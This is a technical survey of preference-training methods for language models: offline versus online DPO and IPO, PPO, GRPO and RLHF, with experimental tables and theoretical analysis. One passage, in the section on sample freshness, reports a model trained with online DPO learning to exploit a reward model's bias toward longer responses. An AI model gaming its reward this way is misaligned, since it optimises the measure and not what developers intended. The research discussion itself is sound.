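To measure quality, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human labels, treated its preferences as ground truth, and used it to relabel the whole dataset. The policies and the online version's preference model each had 770 million parameters and were trained using only these new labels. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent.

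Tang and colleagues compared the win rates of the online and offline versions at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Because of over-optimisation, a comparison of two final checkpoints may only show which run stopped at a better moment. Matching KL divergence does not equalise computation, and the online version needs more of it.

The four datasets were OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. The offline results came from a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online version used a single setting that earlier work had tuned for summarisation. Poor tuning is therefore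 unlikely to explain the offline version's lower scores.

### Five explanations for the gap

Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run.

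Shuffling changed only the order of the data, so neither the responses nor their labels can explain the gap on the other three datasets. In the original order, each pair contains two responses that the policy is likely to generate at that point in training, and shifting the odds between them changes what it generates next. After shuffling, an early update may concern responses that the policy won't generate for thousands of steps, and a late one may correct mistakes that it no longer makes. A little shuffling did no harm, however, and performance fell only when the order became much more random.

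The stored responses may also have been too poor. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the final online policy wrote both responses in every pair. Offline training on these much better responses improved only slightly on the SFT model. They consider this a failure of the theory, because they think it predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data. But IPO's best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, so it need not match a policy that has moved far from that model.

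The third candidate explanation was classification accuracy, but it did not predict how well a policy wrote. The IPO loss trains a policy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, and separate preference models were better at this. They reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. However, online policies identified the better response in less than half of the stored pairs and still wrote better responses than offline policies, which identified it in 60% to 70%. Even among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

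A policy can rank two responses correctly without being likely to write either of them. In these experiments, the probability of the chosen responses fell during both online and offline training, but more sharply offline. The offline policies seem to have improved their ranking mainly by lowering the probability of the rejected responses even more. It remains unclear which other responses became more likely as a result.

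Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap appears only with losses that make one response more likely and another less likely. They replaced IPO with supervised training on the better of two responses. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training matched or slightly beat it. With this loss, though, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as training online. The timing of the data may therefore matter most for losses that also make some responses less likely, such as DPO.

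Finally, they trained larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, to see whether scale would close the gap. The gap narrowed slowly but did not close. They take this as evidence that larger models don't solve the problem, but because the gap shrank with size, the result is weak evidence that it would still be large at 70 billion parameters.

Another experiment varied where the stored pairs came from. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model than when both came from later online checkpoints. The original dataset was also hard to improve on. The SFT model had trained on all of its responses, so they resembled what the policy would write at the start. Offline training still performed worse than online training on this dataset, which suggests that pairs need to be updated as the policy changes, as well as resemble its initial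 responses.

Tang and colleagues left PPO out because its loss requires fresh samples and they saw no clear way to run it offline. Their results show that IPO gains from fresh samples, but they do not rule out other advantages of PPO.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 on a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and included GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value network. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained on pairs of one random correct response and one random incorrect response. For general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT.

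The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and Arena-Hard scores with GPT-4o as judge. The scores are for a 2024 model and are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Training | New responses | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
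| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2. Its preference pairs came from the starting model, so the remaining gap is due to the pairs going out of date as training changed the model, rather than to training on another model's writing.

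On mathematics, generating new responses every 100 updates worked as well as generating them at every update. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' result when they shuffled the data only a little. But the safe interval depends on the task. On general instructions, training with an interval of 100 was too unstable to use, perhaps because 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts.

The choice of loss mattered less than how fresh the data was. Online DPO and GRPO performed equally well on mathematics. On instruction following, online DPO led in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge, and GRPO led on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss averaged over every correct–incorrect pair in a group of responses, and a mixture of that loss with GRPO's, but neither made a substantial difference.

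Two experimental details may have widened the gap between offline and online DPO. In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference model along with the model that generated responses, while offline DPO kept the original reference model. The online policies were therefore freer to move away from their starting point. The instruction runs kept the reference model fixed, but they lasted 1,500 updates, or about 48 passes over the prompts. Repeated training on one model's responses may have hurt offline DPO, although Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by using separate prompts to choose each run's best checkpoint.

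The online DPO on instructions alone that produced the high AlpacaEval score also lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The model's responses grew longer during training as it learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward longer ones. Training on instructions and mathematics together raised the Math500 score to 57.3% and also improved results on the instruction benchmarks. Fresh samples improve a policy on whatever the reward measures, which may not be what developers want.

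Lanchantin and colleagues tested GRPO but not PPO with a value network, so their results are only indirect evidence about PPO. In their experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. The benchmarks differ, but fresh samples could easily account for a lead of that size. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO also closed much of the gap with PPO in dialogue, though not in programming.

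### Online IPO and self-play

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives a theoretical reason to expect a different result from fresh samples, at least with the IPO loss. Offline IPO trains a policy to write responses that people prefer to those in the dataset. Once the policy's responses are clearly better than the dataset's, that comparison provides little further training signal. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the responses used for comparison improve as the policy does.

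A preference model estimates the probability p that the first response beats the second. If h is the shift in the log-odds of the first over the second since the start of training, the online IPO loss for the pair is

p · (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2τ))²

Taken alone, this is lowest at h = (2p − 1) / (2τ). If p is 0.8 and τ is 0.1, the target is 3. If p is 0.5, the target is 0, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds.

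The paper proves that the average update has the same direction as self-play in a game. Two copies of the policy each try to write the preferred response, and each pays a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from the reference model. Training comes to rest only at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither copy could do better by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π) / τ)

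This is the formula for IPO's best policy with the dataset's responses replaced by the policy's own.

The difference between offline and online IPO is clearest when preferences are circular. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by equal margins, and the dataset consists mostly of B. Offline IPO learns to favour A, because A beats B. In online IPO, responses would then be compared with A more often, so C would start to win. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the only equilibrium is an even mixture of them.

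The paper tested the idea with a 770-million-parameter summariser and Google's PaLM 2 as judge. Online IPO's summaries won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO's and 79.1% of comparisons with a reinforcement learning baseline's. Online DPO beat the same baseline 72.7% of the time. The choice of loss may therefore matter more with fresh samples than with fixed pairs, where well-tuned IPO and DPO performed about the same.

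The result is weak evidence about PPO. The baseline used a simpler policy-gradient update, and the researchers chose its settings after 10,000 steps. The other methods had an advantage because the researchers then chose each one's checkpoint, from runs of up to 30,000 steps, based on how often it beat that baseline.

Online IPO and online DPO also did much better than their offline versions. But the researchers warn that their setup strongly favoured online training, because the SFT model could already write good summaries. The online runs also used prompts from the news dataset on which the judge compared the summaries, while the preference pairs came from Reddit posts.

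IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, performed about as well as online IPO. This is another sign that samples don't need to come from exactly the current policy.

### Why samples without new labels can help

A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues make this point with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. In principle, an offline method could learn everything that online training learns. Their experiments still found a gap between the two, which they set out to explain.

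The experiments compared two versions of DPO training, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the TL;DR summarisation data. Both versions used the same loss, settings and number of updates. The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. For the other version, the SFT model generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human labels selected the best and worst as the training pair.

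Swamy and colleagues call the second version online, but all its responses were written before training began, so it would count as offline on Lanchantin and colleagues' scale. Its advantage therefore comes from pairs that the starting model wrote and a reward model labelled, not from sampling new responses during training. It beat ordinary DPO by about 10 to 12 points in win rate, whether training used all the human labels or only a fraction. When Swamy and colleagues gave a DPO-trained policy another round of training on its own responses, it improved again without new human labels.

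They tested several explanations:

- **More training data:** They added enough prompts to nearly triple the online dataset, but the win rate barely changed.
- **A better penalty for leaving the reference model:** Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- **More varied data for the reward model:** They built a new dataset in which the SFT model wrote every response and GPT-4o labelled the pairs. An extra round on the DPO policy's own responses still helped.

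In a control within the last experiment, the original pairs already came from the SFT model, and new pairs from that model gave no advantage over ordinary DPO. This suggests that much of the 10-to-12-point gap came from the mismatch between the policy and the human-labelled summaries, which several other models had written. Only the extra round, which used responses from the newly trained policy, shows a benefit from refreshing the data.

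Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies trained on the same labels from the same starting model. They argue that this is because judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model may need only a few general rules, such as favoring accurate summaries that cover the main points, while a policy has to apply those rules word by word to every post. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, a limited set of labels will train a reward model more reliably than it trains a policy.

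Reinforcement learning then uses the simple reward model to train a policy. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies that could explain the labels, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. DPO could reach the same policy if its search were restricted in the same way, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this without learning the reward first.

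If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. The first cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one became a single simple choice. An extra round with a reward model then raised DPO's win rate by only about one point. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words and their order match a human-written summary. A model that can predict this score must in effect have learned the human-written summary, which it could then simply generate. Here the extra round brought no improvement, while a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

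Both results fit the explanation, but each also has a simpler one. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the human summary, so its scores may have been inaccurate, and no method can gain much from inaccurate scores. Better support comes from an experiment in which a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

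The judge's simplicity also can't fully explain the gap. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, the policy had the preference model's judgements on exactly the responses that an online run had produced. If only the judge's simplicity mattered, the order of those responses should have made little difference. The two findings plausibly describe separate steps, in which a reward model provides better judgements than the policy would learn directly from the labels, and fresh sampling applies those judgements to responses that the policy might write.

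### Where fresh samples matter less

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) separates the effect of using fresh samples from the effect of pushing down the probability of bad responses, which DPO can do. Methods that did either tended to beat offline methods that only imitate good responses, and the benefits added up when a method did both. Offline DPO can already push down bad responses, so it has less to gain from fresh samples than pure imitation does. According to Tang and colleagues, the same paper found no clear advantage for online training when the responses that the reward model scores highest resemble those already in the dataset.

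Fresh samples can even be less effective than a fixed dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2026) reports that the policy's own samples were three times as effective as a fixed dataset when training a Llama 3 model with DPO, but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B. The paper suggests that preference training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer and only later benefits more from high-quality ones. This makes sense if the early policy rarely writes a good response, because a pair of its own samples would then usually compare two poor ones.

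If Swamy and colleagues' explanation is right, online training should have a larger advantage on long tasks, such as those AI agents carry out. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *OffSeeker*. They trained an agent based on Qwen3 8B, entirely offline, to answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agent first learned from 33,000 examples of successful research by stronger models. The resulting SFT model then attempted the tasks itself, and another language model scored its attempts. The researchers matched the best two attempts at each task with the worst two to form about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

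The table compares OffSeeker with two agents that used online reinforcement learning. The benchmarks test web research and general reasoning.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp (Chinese) | BrowseComp (English) | Humanity's Last Exam | XBench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B, DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
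| WebExplorer 8B, online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, OffSeeker scored slightly higher than WebSailor (25.5), an older 32-billion-parameter agent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a strong research agent.

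That conclusion is fair if "strong" means competitive with other 8-billion-parameter agents. The broader claim, that OffSeeker rivals 30-billion-parameter systems trained online, holds only for the weaker of those systems. WebSailor-v2 outscored OffSeeker by more than 16 points on each of the four benchmarks for which the paper reports WebSailor-v2's scores.

Most of OffSeeker's ability also came from SFT. DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points, while online reinforcement learning added between 6.7 and 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2. The two agents differ in size and data, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the training methods. Online training also didn't always bring a large gain. It improved the 9-billion-parameter agent DeepDive by 3.0 points on XBench-DeepSearch but lowered its score by 0.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp.

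A direct test would train the same SFT model with both offline DPO and a full online run. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for only 50 steps, mainly to measure its cost, which came to about $350 in search fees. OffSeeker's preference pairs also came from its own SFT model, like the offline pairs in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, so fresher samples might have improved it more than the modest gain it got from DPO. OffSeeker does show that a developer can get a useful agent without paying for fresher samples.

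### Whether online DPO is still the simple method

Online DPO is simpler than PPO but more complex than offline DPO. Offline DPO on human labels keeps only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model. Online DPO also has to generate text during training, and it needs the reward model unless a program can check the answers.

The loss is still simpler than PPO's, and online DPO's results against GRPO suggest that PPO's more elaborate update may not be necessary. Online DPO doesn't need to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward, and it trains on two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues used groups of eight in their main GRPO runs, so DPO needed less memory for each update. But online DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting, and on mathematics the responses could collapse to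 very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed.

Semi-online DPO removes more of the practical difficulty because many machines can generate responses in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for each update to the policy. A developer can also run it as a series of ordinary DPO jobs, generating and scoring responses before each one. On the mathematics tasks, semi-online DPO performed no measurably worse than fully online training.

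## When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

DPO and RLHF provably reach the same policy if certain assumptions about coverage, the policy class and optimisation hold. When one fails, RLHF often has the advantage, mainly because a reward model can represent preferences that the policy can't. DPO does better when the reward model is weaker than the policy. Much of the evidence comes from examples with only three possible responses, which show how the methods can reach different policies but not how often they do so in language models.

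### Responses that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can reach from a given preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss. The best policy for a reward model has implicit rewards equal to that model's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the scores fit the data as well as possible, the implicit rewards do too. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't protect DPO from errors in reward models, because any policy that exploits such an error is also a solution for DPO.

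Their three-response example shows that DPO also has solutions that PPO can't reach. Call the responses A, B and C. A beat B in the only preference pair, and the reference model produces A and B equally often but never C. If a and b are the policy's probabilities of A and B, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β)

When A is preferred to B, the DPO loss is zero if the policy never produces B, however rarely it produces A. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and a third response, C, 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, but PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out.

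The example only works if the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it produces C 0.1% of the time instead, and β is 0.1. The same policy is then optimal for a reward model that scores C 0.84 higher than A and scores B far below both. A reward model could learn these scores because the single pair doesn't limit C's score, and PPO would then also produce C 90% of the time. Language models normally give every token some probability, so for them the theorem doesn't show a difference between DPO and PPO unless something else limits the reward model.

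PPO has a practical safeguard because it applies the KL penalty to responses the policy has just written, including ones unlike anything in the dataset. DPO never evaluates these responses. Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses, and data covering only a few comparisons per prompt. The DPO policy and the reward model both overrated some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely and learned the optimal policy. But the prompts and responses were arbitrary labels, so the networks couldn't generalize from familiar responses to similar new ones, as a language model can.

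In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that Xu's example puts no limit on DPO's reward errors and needs unanimous preferences, which only unbounded rewards can produce. In their own example, the true rewards are bounded, and DPO's implicit rewards are almost right for A and B, the two responses the reference model produces. If both implicit rewards are 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, A and B are each about 10% less likely than they should be. The missing probability goes to C, which the reference model never produces, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

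This example still needs a response with zero probability under the reference model. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, add that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever output such a policy.

The guarantees that Song and colleagues prove are more informative, because they apply without any zeros. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

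C · √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's responses, and C measures coverage. For DPO, C is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above the reference model's. If the policy can be any distribution, C is at least the number of possible responses, which is so large that the guarantee promises nothing.

For RLHF, C covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, which is 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can still be very large, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response far more likely. The theory gives RLHF a better guarantee than DPO, but that guarantee is probably loose for language models.

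The guarantee also depends on the limit on the scores. Without it, a reward model could give C a very high score and RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers often clip or normalise rewards during PPO, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no natural limit. Azar and colleagues similarly suggest that a regularised reward model keeps RLHF close to the reference model.

### Adding PPO's penalty to DPO

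If DPO's main weakness is that its KL penalty applies only to responses in the dataset, extending the penalty to other responses should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on fixed preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. HyPO must generate text during training, but it needs no reward model, value network or new labels.

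| Model | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | TL;DR win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | KL divergence from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | KL divergence from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and wrote better summaries. On MT-Bench, it only avoided lowering the Llama model's score, which was 8.10 before any of this training. Song and colleagues note that PPO had higher win rates on TL;DR than HyPO in an earlier paper with a similar set-up. Controlling the KL divergence therefore seems to explain only part of PPO's advantage on TL;DR.

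### When the policy can't express the true reward

Gopalan and colleagues work out what DPO does when the network can't represent the best policy. Each policy that the network can represent has its own implicit rewards, and these predict how often people would choose one response over another. DPO selects the policy that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_π(y ≻ y′))

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′, p* is the true chance that people prefer y, and p_π is the chance that the policy's implicit rewards predict. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express.

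DPO finds a policy that predicts every choice correctly if one exists, however many comparisons each pair has. Otherwise, its policy will get some choices wrong, and the errors will tend to fall on the pairs with the fewest comparisons. More data of the same kind or better optimisation won't fix this, because the model is misspecified.

The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time. From most to least likely, the order is A, C, B when θ is positive and B, C, A when θ is negative. No value of θ gives the order of the rewards, which is B, A, C.

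Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. The policy's implicit rewards for these two differ by βθ, and their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets θ to about 1/β. This correctly ranks A above C but also makes B, the best response, less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model uses all three rewards and lowers θ instead, because the policy gains more reward from producing B more often than it loses from producing A less often.

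The table shows how large the effect is when β = 2. The figures are a calculation from the paper's set-up, not experimental results.

| Policy | θ | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing only A and C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
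| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.13 |

DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. A smaller β widens the gap between the methods. At β = 0.1, DPO would choose A almost every time, for a reward of about 2, while RLHF would choose B, for a reward of almost 3.

This failure occurs only when some pairs are compared much more often than others. If developers drew both responses in each pair from this reference model, the three pairs would be equally common, and DPO would do almost as well as RLHF. The original DPO recipe draws responses this way, but many public datasets contain other models' responses, most of which appear in only one comparison.

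Equal counts can also make DPO lower the expected reward. If the reference model has θ = 2, it produces A 87% of the time. DPO with equal counts lowers θ, and the expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.88. RLHF would raise θ, and so would DPO if the pairs appeared as often as this reference model would generate them. Sampling pairs from the reference model therefore avoids this problem in both versions of the example.

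RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy. In this example, the reward model can give the three responses any scores, while the policy has only one parameter, θ. If the reward model could express only the policy's implicit rewards, RLHF would also reach θ = 0.5, as Swamy and colleagues' theorem implies. No reward model could learn B's score without some comparisons that include B.

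The reference model in the table produces each response a third of the time, so coverage is as good as it can be. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage isn't enough for DPO to find the best policy. This is consistent with the guarantee from Song and colleagues, because that guarantee assumes DPO's implicit rewards are nearly accurate, and no value of θ makes them so in this example.

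### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO, a variant of DPO, to reach RLHF's solution without a reward model. It relies on the fact that different rewards can lead RLHF to the same policy. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B barely changes RLHF's choice of θ when β is large, because any change in θ gains about as much of the added reward from one response as it loses from the other.

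The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 are therefore the sum of a part that the policy can act on (−0.5, 0.5 and 0) and a part that it can't (2.5, 2.5 and 1). DPO has to account for A's lead over C with θ alone. AuxDPO adds a trainable number to each response's implicit reward, and these numbers can account for the part that the policy can't act on. Then βθ only has to match the −0.5, so θ is −0.25 when β = 2. RLHF moves θ in the same direction. Setting θ to −0.25 raises the expected reward to 2.09.

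For a language model, AuxDPO adds two such numbers for each preference pair, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected. A penalty discourages combinations that would change RLHF's best policy. But a language model has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so in general that policy stays exactly the same only if all the added numbers are zero. AuxDPO can then differ from DPO only because the penalty allows some change to the policy. It is therefore less certain that the added numbers have the same effect in a real model as in the example.

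The experiments used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two test sets, MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2. Accuracy was how often a model gave a higher score to the correct or preferred answer. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test set and training data. The differences were largest after training on UltraFeedback, whose examples differ from those in the tests. With Qwen3 0.6B, for instance, DPO lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

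They also had Llama 3.1 8B answer the MMLU-Pro questions, which cover difficult academic subjects. The model scored 25.4% before preference training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

These are large gains over DPO, but the comparison doesn't include RLHF, so we can't tell whether AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF, as it was designed to. DPO may also have been poorly tuned, since it trailed IPO by almost five points after training on UltraFeedback, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found the two about equal after tuning both.

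### When the reference model favours the rejected response

The condition that Yang and colleagues add fails when the reference model favours a rejected response too strongly for training to reverse. The best policy's log-odds for the chosen response equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. If the rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.1, training adds 10 to the log-odds, so the best policy still favours the rejected response if the reference model made it more than 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. Such ratios are not unusual for long responses, because small differences at each token multiply.

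RLHF shares this target. The strength of DPO's update on a pair depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which response the reference model favoured. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 and still has a weight of 0.27 after moving by the required 10, where the policy reaches the shared target. This counts against Yang and colleagues, who argue that DPO also has updates that become too weak to stop the policy favouring the rejected response. Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, changes the target by adding a constraint that favours the chosen response.

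### Which network is weaker

Gopalan's example gives RLHF a perfect reward model, but real reward models have limits too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* considers all four combinations of policy and reward model, each with or without limits. It assumes exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference model.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
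|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO reaches it, but RLHF may not |
| Policy can't | RLHF finds the best available policy, but DPO may not | Either method can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the available policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. DPO searches for the available policy that best predicts people's choices, which may not be the same one. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF loses information in the first stage and can't recover it in the second. DPO avoids this loss because it has no separate reward-modeling stage.

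The paper builds both cases from the same three responses. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model produces all three equally often. The limited network can only place C exactly halfway between A and B.

If this limit applies to the policy, the policy can make C unlikely only by strongly favouring one of A and B over the other. People choose A and B equally often, so favouring either one predicts their choices badly. DPO therefore stays at the reference model for any β, with an expected reward of 0.67. With a small β, RLHF strongly favours A or B and reaches a reward close to 1.

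If the limit applies to the reward model instead, the results reverse. The reward model's best fit to the data gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO, now with an unrestricted policy, makes C unlikely and earns close to 1. Gopalan and colleagues call such examples degenerate because their rewards are so symmetrical, but this one still shows that whichever method fits people's choices with the weaker network does worse.

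When both networks are limited, DPO and RLHF perform equally well if the networks can express exactly the same rewards. Otherwise, there is no general rule for which method does better. The paper gives examples in which the method with the less flexible network does better because the rewards that network can express happen to suit the task.

Fresh samples change some of these results. If only the policy is limited, online DPO can end up with the same policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. If the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF, because it learns from comparisons of the policy's current responses. But this result assumes access to people's true preferences about the new responses, whereas Tang and colleagues' experiments used judgements from a preference model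 trained on old labels.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* argues that in practice the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose each token according to how good the rest of the response is likely to be. The value of an unfinished response under the RLHF objective is

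β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might finish it. Even a simple reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, becomes complicated when the policy has to predict from an opening sentence how often the reference model would go on to get the answer right. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of the gap, that judging is easier than writing, rests on a similar idea.

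Developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and this could favour DPO. Ivison and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since PPO's lead grew when they used a larger reward model.

The paper also argues that PPO did worse than DPO in DPO's original sentiment experiment because the reward model was weak. That can't be the full explanation, because PPO did worse even with the true reward.

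### Limiting each network in turn

The paper tested the four cases on GPT-2 large, using prompts from a safety dataset. A separate model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. The researchers used this scorer directly as the strong reward model. For the weak one, they trained only the last block and output layer of a network. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

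The results matched the predictions. RLHF did better with a perfect reward and a weakened policy, while DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. DPO also did better when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

When neither network was weakened, RLHF's advantage grew as the reward multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4. The theory predicts this, because online DPO's loss closely approximates the RLHF objective only when the implicit rewards are near the true ones, and the approximation gets worse as the rewards get larger.

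These experiments fairly test the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but they provide little evidence of its size in modern models. The DPO runs were online, and in the theory, online DPO learns from the true preferences about its new responses. A weak reward model trained once on old comparisons has less information. When the reward model was weak, DPO may therefore have won partly because of better labels, as well as a stronger network.

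### Learning a simple reward from limited data

Even when both networks can represent the true reward, they may need different amounts of data to learn it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves this for a task in which the model writes two tokens. Each token has d features, but only k of them affect the first token's reward. The paper measures the average squared error in the learned reward difference between paired responses after training on n comparisons.

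| Method | Error after n comparisons |
|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k features | At most of order k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | At most of order √(k log d / n) |
| DPO | Of order d / n |

The reward depends on only a few features, and the reward model can use this. DPO can't, because the right probability for the first token also depends on which second tokens the reference model is likely to write and how good they are. The policy that maximises the reward therefore depends on almost all d features.

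This matters more when people care about fewer features. The paper cites an experiment in which a reward model worked well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. For d = 4,096, a typical width for an 8-billion-parameter model, the formulas imply that DPO needs about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons for the same error. This estimate ignores the formulas' constants, which could change it considerably.

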